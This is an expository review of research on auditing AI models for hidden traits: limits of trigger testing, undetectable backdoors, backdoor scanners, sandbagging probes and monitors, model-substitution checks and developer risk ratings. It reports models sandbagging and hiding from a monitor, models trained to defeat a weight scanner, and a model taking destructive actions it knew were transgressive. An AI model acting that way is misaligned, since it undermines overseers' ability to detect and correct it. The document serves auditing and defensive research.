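Srivastava asks how accurately a tester who sees only a model's outputs can estimate the harm it will do in use. Let m be the number of random test inputs, ε the chance that a test input is a trigger, and δ the chance that an input in real use is one. Harm is a loss between 0 and 1 for each input, and L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that misbehaves on triggers, and proves that any method of estimating the average loss in use has an expected error of at least

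(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for one of the two.

Suppose one input in 10,000 is a trigger in the test, but one in five is in real use. Suppose also that the unsafe model does harm on every trigger and never otherwise. Its risk in use is then 20%, while the safe model's is zero. A test with 1,000 inputs contains no trigger about 90% of the time, and the two models then give the same answers. The formula gives an error of at least 4.5 percentage points, and a tighter version of the same argument doubles this bound to 9 points.

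The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The models must behave identically on every input that isn't a trigger, so the theorem doesn't cover a backdoor that slightly changes other answers. Triggers must also be much more common in use than in testing. If they were equally rare in both, the bound in the example would fall to about 0.002 percentage points, too small to rule out an accurate estimate of the average risk. Srivastava also assumes that the two models' outputs never overlap on triggers, but the bound doesn't need this, since overlap would only make the models harder to tell apart.

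A tester might do better by choosing each input based on earlier answers. For such adaptive testers, Srivastava proves a bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε), which in the example is again only about 0.002 points. The proof relies on placing the triggers at random so that testers have no way to seek them out, but the triggers then appear as rarely in use as in testing.

To show that adaptive testers can also face a large error, Srivastava makes a cryptographic assumption. Someone in the deployment environment holds a secret key for producing triggers, and the tester can't compute triggers without it. This assumption fits a planted backdoor better than the car, because a tester who suspects a problem with snow can test the car in snow.

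### A probe does not remove the need for triggers

Srivastava also claims that an auditor can get around these limits with a probe that recognises triggers from the model's internals. Let α₁ be the probe's sensitivity, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly clears, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk to within ε_R, with a chance of at most η of a larger error, the auditor supposedly needs

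m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) × ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and as many from testing. If α₀ and α₁ are both 90%, then γ is 0.8, and an estimate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 61,700 of each.

The method is sound for estimating how common triggers are in real use. If this probe flags 18% of inputs, the auditor can subtract the 10% false-alarm rate and divide by γ to estimate correctly that 10% are triggers.

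The next step, which estimates the loss on triggers and on other inputs, contains an error. Suppose the model does harm on every trigger and on no other input, so the true risk is 10%. Even with unlimited data, Srivastava's formula would put the risk at 1.2%. The proof therefore doesn't establish the bound.

The key assumption is that the auditor has inputs from real use and knows the probe's error rates on them. With such inputs, the auditor could run the model and score its answers without a probe. By the standard inequality Srivastava uses, 738 scored answers are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A probe could still help if the answers are hard to score. But before release, an auditor may have no inputs that contain the trigger, which was also the problem with using the sleeper-agent probe in an audit.

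### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, such as a bank that orders a model to approve or reject loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

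The first theorem assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, the company can plant a backdoor whatever the training procedure, and no efficient tester who only queries the model can tell it from one without the backdoor. A bank that reads the weights might notice the added mechanism, but without the key the bank still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

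The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient auditor can distinguish a backdoored network of this kind from an honestly trained one. The company can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while still following the prescribed training algorithm. Running many efficient tests wouldn't help, because together they are still an efficient test.

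Neither theorem rules out that an auditor with a language model's weights could find its backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept that leaves open the case where training adjusts all of a network's weights, as it normally does. The theorems also concern backdoors that a company plants on purpose, so they don't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable ones.

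*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later proofs cover pretrained image models and, for some networks, auditors with unlimited computing power. All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data may have less freedom. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn a trigger from examples, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it.

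Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. The client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. The client could also average the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which disables a backdoor if the change that triggers it is small compared with the noise.

### Detection against every possible attacker

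*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on backdoor detection that doesn't depend on cryptography. An attacker replaces some of the training data with poisoned examples, and the developer then trains a model on the data as usual. The detector has to decide whether the data were poisoned. Its error rate must stay below a fixed level for every pair of clean and poisoned data distributions that differ enough.

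Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if a data point can take infinitely many values, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%, the rate of random guessing, even with access to the training data and the distribution of clean data. If the number of possible values is finite, the minimum training set size needed for a guarantee grows roughly with the square root of that number. When clean and poisoned data differ nearly as much as possible, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% requires at least 10 examples for a small table of flower measurements, at least a billion for a table of census records, and at least 10⁹⁴² for the MNIST images of handwritten digits.

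That last number is so large because the detector has to work for every possible distribution. The possible MNIST images include every arrangement of grey pixels, and nearly all of these look like static. An auditor who knows that the clean images are digits, or roughly what the trigger looks like, has a much easier problem. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios and conclude that any useful detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker. They also criticise almost all published defences because their results cover only backdoored models, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown.

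### Guaranteed detection under stated conditions

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a certified backdoor detector for image classifiers, makes such assumptions explicit. An attacker usually wants a trigger that is hard to see and still works if the image is slightly blurred or noisy. A noisy copy of an ordinary image will therefore sometimes be similar enough to a triggered image that the classifier assigns it to the attacker's class. CBD adds random noise to one image from each class and calculates how often the classifier assigns the noisy copies to each class. If the classifier assigns them to one class too often, CBD flags the model.

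To decide how often is too often, the auditor trains some clean models on a small clean dataset and uses their scores to set a threshold, s. CBD is then guaranteed to detect a backdoor if

Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

where Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the test images and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For each triggered image, some share of its noisy copies still goes to the attacker's class, and π is the smallest such share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve.

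With σ = 1 and s = 0.3, a trigger that survives the noise 90% of the time is certain to be detected if it changes the image by less than 1.81. A trigger that survives only half the time has to change the image by less than 0.52 for detection to be certain.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each of four image datasets. All the triggers were small random patterns. The table shows the best results among the settings they tried.

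| Dataset | Backdoors detected | Detection guaranteed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The guarantee covers far fewer models when triggers are larger. In another experiment, the trigger was a small square added to traffic signs. It was detected in 90% of models at the most sensitive setting, but the condition guaranteed detection in only 15%.

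CBD also has a limit on its false alarm rate, which depends on how many of the highest clean scores the auditor discards as outliers when setting the threshold. With many clean models, the limit approaches 5% if the auditor discards none, and 24% at the most sensitive setting, where the auditor discards a fifth of the scores. The limit also assumes that models trained on the small dataset tend to score higher than ordinary clean models, as they did in the experiments.

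An auditor with a clean verdict doesn't know Δ or π, because there may be no trigger to measure. The auditor can therefore conclude only that the model has no backdoor that satisfies the condition. The certificate doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or target classes, and it misses WaNet, which warps each image subtly. Xiang and colleagues point out that noise at test time largely disables WaNet, so a defender could combine detection of robust triggers with noise that breaks fragile ones.

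### Scanning language models for triggers

No comparable guarantee exists for the recent trigger scanners for language models, but some have performed well in tests. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples memorised during training, then looks for recurring strings and checks whether they affect the model as triggers would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

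At face value, a clean verdict from this scanner multiplies the odds of such a backdoor by 0.12, which is strong evidence against one. The false-alarm rate is less certain, since zero false alarms out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. The scanner was also less reliable on backdoors that insert insecure code, whose output varies more. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six such models.

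The method may also miss triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to the topic of Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the complete scanner, but the scanner would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

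Khilar's scanner looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. It needs the original model the suspect was fine-tuned from, along with about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original. For each token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on that token, then compares the result with those for the clean versions. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The scanner ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

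It found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In its detection test, it flagged two of six clean models before an adjustment for the overall size of the weight changes, and none after. These samples support a sensitivity of at least 81% and a false-alarm rate, after the adjustment, of at most 39%, each at 95% confidence. The task was artificial, and weight-based detectors may not work as well on larger models. Khilar cites one whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. If the scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.65 means catching about 14% of backdoors at a 5% false-alarm rate.

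Two other detectors illustrate typical false-alarm rates. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks add-ons for image generators, detected 96.55% of backdoored ones and flagged 10.95% of clean ones. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector that checks individual prompts. On clean models, the detector flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts, although the researchers had set its threshold to flag 5%.

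Khilar also trained models to evade the weight scanner by penalising high scores on the scanner's own measure. The scanner failed to identify the trigger in any of the eight resulting models, though the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't change. The measure was only a proxy for the backdoor. When Khilar took a backdoored model and restored every weight the scanner reads to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

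## What a second test adds

An extra test reduces misses only if it catches cases that the others miss. Testing erased embeddings with several families of classifier exposed traits that one classifier missed, and probes matched to a type of deception usually did better than a general probe. But the blue team in the sandbagging game had transcripts, prompts and a probe, and in the first phase it still cleared a model that was sandbagging on many tasks.

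### Cases that a test cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes any observer, whether a model, a human grader or a probe, by the cases it can't tell apart. Grouping those cases partitions the set of all possible cases.

Suppose a model's internal state reflects whether it knows the answer to each question and whether it recognises a test. This gives four possible states. A sandbagging model would deliberately fail in state A, where both are true. The knowledge probe below fires whenever the model knows the answer, and the sandbagging probe fires only in state A.

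| State | Knows the answer | Recognises a test | Knowledge probe | Sandbagging probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| C | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The knowledge probe reads 1 in both A and B. An auditor who used only this probe to compare test questions with real ones would find no difference, even though the model distinguishes them. Equal readings prove that the underlying states are the same only if the probe loses no information about the state, while any difference in readings proves that the states differ.

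Mahran's join criterion follows from this. Another test lets the auditor tell more states apart only if it separates a pair that no existing test separates. A second knowledge probe with the same readings would add nothing, even if it came from a different layer. The sandbagging probe helps because it separates A from B, although C and D still look alike.

A probe that fires whenever the model recognises a test would be even better, because together with the knowledge probe it separates all four states. An auditor who already had those two probes would learn nothing more from the sandbagging probe, so the value of a test depends on which other tests are in use.

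### When the model writes the evidence

Some audit evidence comes from the model itself. Suppose the auditor has the knowledge probe and the model's written reasoning, in which an honest model would state both facts. The probe's result will contradict a false claim not to know the answer, but it won't contradict what a model in state A writes as though it were in state B.

Mahran proves a general version, the redundancy bound. A model that controls one channel of evidence can hide only the distinctions that every other channel misses. The bound requires the auditor to compare the channels and reject any combination of readings that no single state could produce. The other channels must also keep giving true readings whatever the model does to the one it controls.

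A system log adds an independent source of evidence if the model can't edit it. So does a probe if the model can't shape the activations the probe reads, but researchers have trained models to defeat particular probes. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't add an independent source, because the model writes the explanation too.

Mahran cites an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) in which a monitor read both the reasoning and the answers of models told to sandbag. The monitor approved 2% to 6% of successful sandbagging attempts when the models didn't know about it, and 16% to 36% when they knew and tried to hide from it. The redundancy bound offered no protection because the models wrote both the reasoning and the answers. The monitor still caught most of these attempts, perhaps because the models knew it would read their output but didn't know what it would check.

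### Exact imitation and honest weakness

A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could, in principle, answer everything exactly as the weaker model does. No number of tests of its answers could then tell the two apart. The auditor would need evidence other than its answers, or would have to change the model by training it or adding noise, which might disrupt the imitation.

A test can detect an imperfect imitation on any input where the evaluator can tell the two models' replies apart. Detecting it shows only that the model is not the weaker one. To conclude that the model is hiding something, the auditor must also assume something about how honest models behave.

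Mahran's example shows how a test for concealment can flag only honest models. A judge shows a model 20 worked solutions, one valid and one flawed for each final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only each solution's final answer and accepts any reply that gives the same answer. One model also reads the reasoning but hides this, and it passes every time. Another, an honest model, misreads 8 as 3, so it gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and 8 and must fail on one or the other. If the judge treats failure as a sign of concealment, it flags the honest model and clears the concealing one.

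Real concealing models would make mistakes, so this detector might catch a sizable share of them. A study that tested it only on concealing models would then report good sensitivity without revealing the problem. Mahran recommends also testing genuinely weak models that perform at the level the concealing models pretend to. In the sandbagging game, the padded small model served this purpose, and the blue team wrongly flagged it.

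A second judge who reads only the reasoning would improve the test. The concealing model, which always replies with a valid solution, would fail on all ten flawed solutions. But so would a model that really can't follow the reasoning, and the two judges together still couldn't tell the two models apart.

### What the theory leaves out

Mahran's proofs assume that an observer either can or can't tell two cases apart, and that the same input always gets the same reply, but real detectors are noisy. Repeating a test may reduce the noise even if it separates no new pair of states, and a test that separates a new pair may do it unreliably. The guarantee that a weak model will fail also requires the auditor to try both inputs that the model confuses, which is hard to ensure when there are too many inputs to try.

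The undetectability result covers only exact imitation. Mahran doesn't show that a real model could work out how a weaker one would answer every question, or that it would choose to. Auditors are more likely to face inexact imitation, and how well that survives repeated or adaptive testing remains an open question.

Under the theory, copying also counts as a way of telling inputs apart, so a language model that can repeat its prompt would pass the judge's test without understanding any of the solutions. For such models, the theory is more informative about the limits of tests than about what they can establish.

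### Misses that coincide

The join criterion determines whether another test could help, but an auditor also needs to know by how much. If two tests each miss a share m of true cases, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Each of the two tests in the table misses 20% of models with the property and flags 5% of models without it. The last column assumes a prior probability of 10% and independent false alarms.

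| Correlation of misses | Both tests miss | Second test misses, among cases the first missed | Probability of the property after two clean verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 2.4% |

After one clean verdict from a single test, the probability that a model has the property would be 2.3%. If both tests miss exactly the same models, two clean verdicts are slightly weaker evidence than one, because the second test detects no additional models with the property, while its false alarms remove some models without it from the cleared group.

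Two tests' misses can be correlated even when the tests have nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose both tests catch the same three quarters of concealing models, and each independently misses 80% of the remaining quarter. Each test then misses 20% of all concealing models, and 16% get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. A model that has learned to hide from detectors in general would be one of the hard cases.

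Most evidence on correlated errors comes from language models that grade other models' answers. Mahran cites one finding that repeated samples from the same grader add little when their errors are correlated, and another that frontier models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither finding is about detectors for hidden traits, but both suggest that it is risky to assume two tests' errors are independent.

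The auditor can treat the two tests as one detector by running both on the same model organisms and counting how many both tests miss. This is simpler than estimating the correlation, and it takes the same number of model organisms as measuring a single detector.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The auditor also has to decide what to do when the tests disagree. These are the results for the same two tests if all their errors are independent:

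| Rule | True cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 5% |
| Flag the model if either test flags it | 4% | 9.75% |
| Flag the model only if both tests flag it | 36% | 0.25% |

Counting a model as flagged if any test flags it makes a clean verdict as strong as possible, but each added test makes a false alarm more likely. With five tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, about 23% of models without the property would get at least one flag. Requiring every test to flag the model makes a flagged verdict very convincing, raising a 10% prior to about 97%. However, a clean verdict then leaves a 3.9% probability that the model has the property, which is higher than with one test.

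The comparison also favors two tests because they raise more false alarms than one. To keep the total false alarm rate near 5% under the "any flag" rule, each of the two tests can flag only 2.5% of models without the property. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, each test then misses about 30% of models with the property. Together they miss 9% if the misses are independent and 19% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, which is barely better than the single test's 20%. If the false alarms also overlap, the thresholds can be somewhat looser.

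Under a third rule, the auditor runs a second, different test only on models that the first test flags, and the second result decides the verdict for those models. With the same two tests as in the table, this rule gives the same verdicts as requiring both tests to flag the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, however, only the 125 that the first test flagged would need the second test. Running it on fewer models makes it practical to use a slower and better test, such as training the model on examples of the task or searching for a backdoor's trigger.

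A follow-up test can't recover cases that the first test cleared, so the first test should have a low threshold. Lowering it until 20% of models without the property are flagged would raise its sensitivity to about 95%, again assuming bell curves. The auditor would then follow up on 275 of the 1,000 models. If the follow-up independently catches 95% of true cases and falsely flags 1% of the other models, the two tests together miss about 10% of models with the property and falsely flag 0.2% of those without it.

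### Checking which model a service runs

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines many tests to detect a different kind of hidden property. Companies that sell coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a developer, usually base the price on the model they claim to use. A company could save money by secretly running a cheaper model, such as a quantised copy of the claimed one, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An auditor who can only use the service wants to know whether it runs the claimed model.

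An honest company may change how the agent behaves, for example by switching off the model's reasoning or adding a system prompt. Lu and colleagues therefore list six to nine permitted configurations for each claimed model. They run the model in each one beforehand and accuse a service only if its behaviour fits none of them. For honest services claiming to run Qwen3.5-27B, comparing against all the permitted configurations instead of only the default reduced the rate of false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%.

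The narrow comparison produced more false alarms when it had more data. On evidence from the agent's coding work, its average false-alarm rate across six settings rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. This was a proxy error, because the test measured departure from the default settings, which a larger sample detected more reliably.

One of CertClaim's channels is a ranking test for models whose weights are public. For each prompt, the auditor generates 50 short responses with the claimed model, then scores the service's response and ranks it among them. If the service runs the same model in the same configuration, its response is one more draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. A different model may produce some ranks more often than others.

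Small differences between models take many prompts to detect. Lu and colleagues tested this channel on a copy of the coding model Devstral whose weights they had reduced to 6 bits:

| Prompts | Honest services flagged | 6-bit copy caught |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| 1,600 | 1.2% | 91.7% |

A clean verdict from this channel barely changes the odds that the service runs the 6-bit copy when the test uses 400 prompts (it multiplies them by 0.98), but with 1,600 prompts it multiplies them by 0.08. The detection rates are 1/12 with 400 prompts and 11/12 with 1,600, so each may come from only 12 audits. If so, the 95% confidence lower bound on the detection rate with 1,600 prompts is 66%.

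The same increase did not help with two other substitutes, which Lu and colleagues made by mixing up to 25% of an earlier Devstral's weights into the claimed model. The ranking test detected them at most 8.3% of the time at any budget. This fits a general limit they prove. Suppose a test wrongly flags honest services at most 5% of the time, and the substitute's output distribution differs from that of some permitted configuration by at most δ per observation (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event). The probability that the test detects the substitute after N observations is then at most 5% + Nδ. For example, if δ is 0.0001, the probability is at most 15% after 1,000 observations.

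### What the other channels add

No single test worked for every claimed model. In distinguishing each model from its hardest-to-detect substitute, the ranking test had an AUROC of 1.00 on two open models but 0.48 on Devstral. A test that compares how a service continues Wikipedia passages scored 1.00 on all five commercial models but 0.37 on Qwen3.5-27B. A test based on the agent's coding work, including the order of its actions and the length of its messages, scored 1.00 on GPT-5.4 but 0.46 on Claude Opus 5.5.

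Lu and colleagues combine the sources of evidence with a version of the "any flag" rule. They reject a configuration if any source contradicts it strongly enough, and they divide the 5% false-alarm allowance equally among the sources. With three sources (the coding evidence and two separate probes), each gets about 1.7%. This keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however the errors are correlated.

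They then flag the service only if they can reject every permitted configuration. Suppose there are two configurations, and the ranking test contradicts one while the coding evidence contradicts the other. If they checked each result separately against the configuration that fits it best, they wouldn't flag the service. But no single configuration fits both results, so the service can't be running the claimed model as permitted. Mahran's redundancy bound requires the same kind of consistency check.

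In the table, "disguised" substitutes run in a permitted configuration, and "mixed" services send only part of their traffic to a substitute. All figures are averages over the settings tested.

| Evidence | AUROC, hardest substitute | Disguised substitutes caught | Mixed services caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding work only | 0.711 | 74.6% | 36.3% |
| Separate probes only | 0.948 | 94.2% | 86.1% |
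| Both, each channel chooses a configuration | 0.954 | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| Both, one configuration must fit everything | 0.954 | 96.0% | 90.5% |

The probes account for most of the detection, and adding the coding evidence improves the averages by only a few points. The coding evidence matters more if the company recognises the probes, which look different from ordinary coding requests, and answers them with the genuine model. When Lu and colleagues simulated a company that did this for half of the ranking prompts, detection fell to 15% for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B and to 10% for another near-copy. The researchers still caught every substitute that the coding evidence could distinguish from the claimed model, as the redundancy bound would suggest, because the company controlled only one channel.

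The guarantee CertClaim is named for limits the chance of a false accusation but not the chance that a substitute passes. Lu and colleagues also prove that the method will probably catch any substitute that differs enough from every permitted configuration, but an auditor can't know how much an unknown substitute differs. A user who gets a clean verdict therefore has to rely mostly on the measured detection rates.

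### Choosing the next test after seeing the last

CertClaim's main procedure fixes the number of tasks in advance, but many auditors choose each test after seeing the last result and stop when they are satisfied. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what an auditor can conclude from such an audit. They define a failure as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q.

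The audit tests two hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failing group exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that, at some point within a budget of m observations, the auditor's strategy will start selecting failing groups and continue to do so. Rejecting the model's hypothesis means the audit has found a failure, and rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means the system has passed this audit.

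Zhou and colleagues test the model's hypothesis by betting. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each answer before seeing whether it is correct. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy is really 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and a right answer by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If accuracy is exactly 85%, the expected multiplier is

0.85 × (0.60/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.40/0.15) = 1

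so the auditor gains nothing on average. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can choose new groups after every answer and stop at any time, and the false-alarm rate will still be at most 5%. In this example, four wrong answers among the first six are enough to reach 20.

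Lu and colleagues describe a similar procedure for repeated audits of a service. They convert each audit's p-value, which is small when the evidence against the claim is strong, into a multiplier such as 0.5/√p. Two audits with p = 0.01 each multiply the money by 5, which raises it from 1 to 25 and justifies an accusation. A p-value of 1 halves the money. Keeping a single running total avoids the build-up of false alarms that comes with running five separate tests at 5% each. Each audit still needs new tasks and separate calibration data.

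### When passing an audit shows robustness

To test the auditor's hypothesis, the auditor bets the other way, that accuracy is above q. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do this usefully before observation m, because until then the results might be identical to those from an audit that is about to find a failing group. A test that often passed good systems early would pass systems with a failing group just as often.

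Passing takes more data even after that point. If the auditor bets on 95% accuracy, each right answer multiplies the money by only 1.12, so reaching 20 takes 27 right answers in a row. The auditor can then conclude only that at least one group selected from observation m onwards met the threshold.

A pass establishes robustness only if the auditor's strategy meets a further condition, which Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency. Whenever a failing group exists, the auditor's selections must eventually settle on groups below the threshold. The two hypotheses then become exact opposites as m grows without limit, because a consistent strategy settles on failing groups exactly when such groups exist. Strategies that combine learning from past results with enough exploration can meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't specify how large m has to be.

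Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered science questions and made it less accurate in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the failure was could detect it in 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who sampled evenly across subjects, or learned where to look from a small initial sample, often passed the flawed system. An adaptive auditor, which used a small neural network after each result to predict the worst answers, found failures much more often.

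Another audit covered a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest agreement without access to the category labels.

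Even with a consistent strategy and an unlimited budget, a pass covers only the average score in groups above the minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in these experiments. A backdoor that fires on one input in 10,000 can lower the average accuracy of a group that size by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a model with such a backdoor could pass.

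## How developers and auditors report that no hidden trait was found

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, and tests are most likely to miss misalignment that the model conceals.

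Anthropic's "low" rating for Opus 5.5 means that it considers a catastrophe unlikely, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has no concealed goal. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports that it looked for something and didn't find it. For example, it saw no indication that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). The value of such a finding depends on how thoroughly the testers looked.

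### The argument for a low rating

The argument appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which treats misalignment the company knows about separately from misalignment it may have missed. Missed misalignment could be pervasive, affecting the model in most situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some, as a backdoor does.

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the models | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
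|---|---|---|
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Only the first row claims that something is probably absent. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic claims low expected harm and has more confidence in safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach). This seems sensible, since sampled tests are bad at finding behaviour with a rare trigger.

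In the first row, the risk is the chance that the model has the trait times the chance that the safeguards then fail. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the model has the trait, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If the tests were less sensitive than Anthropic thought and the 5% should have been 20%, the risk would be 8%, so the estimate depends heavily on the tests even with safeguards.

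Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for its judgment that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the finished models each suggest that it is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

None of the four lines of evidence is enough to support the conclusion alone, so the argument works only if each adds something to the others. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were free of hidden misalignment, and Anthropic believes they were partly because of earlier rounds of similar tests. A trait that those tests always miss would therefore make two of the four lines wrong.

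The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the argument. The review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence against a concealed goal, because a model with such a goal could write a favourable review.

Another claim is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting without detection. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar argument, that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Such arguments weaken as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

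The Risk Report lists four limitations. Covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, evaluation awareness may be more common, context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful, and a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Running more of the same tests would do little to address any of these limitations.

### Ratings that carry over to the next model

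Anthropic's system cards explain how a new model changes the most recent overall assessment, if at all, instead of rebuilding this argument for every release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low. It had already given Claude Fable 5 that rating, and it reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, that it showed no new concerning alignment properties, and that its covert capabilities did not reduce Anthropic's confidence.

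Basing the second rating on the first saves work, but any mistake in the first carries over to the second. Within six weeks, Anthropic raised its general estimate of the risk.

| Model | Release | Result on the automated behavioural audit | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Best so far | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Slightly worse than Opus 5 | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Best so far | Low |

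The automated behavioural audit is Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test and puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 did better on it than Opus 5 but received a worse rating. Anthropic attributes the worse rating to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

The change was reasonable. If a model does something its tests gave no reason to expect, the tests are less sensitive than people thought, and clean results for other models deserve less confidence too. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

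In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the models' misalignment risk is low. But Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed the next threshold for biological risk, and describes borderline risk ratings as "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. It is also unclear what result would have changed the misalignment rating. Unless a developer says in advance which results would change the rating, readers can't tell how likely the same rating would have been if the model were misaligned.

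### Tests that the model recognises

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing, and interpretability, which is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

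Interpretability can produce convincing evidence that a hidden property is present. When the earlier Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, Anthropic's internal analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that they were transgressive. The transcripts alone might not have revealed this awareness.

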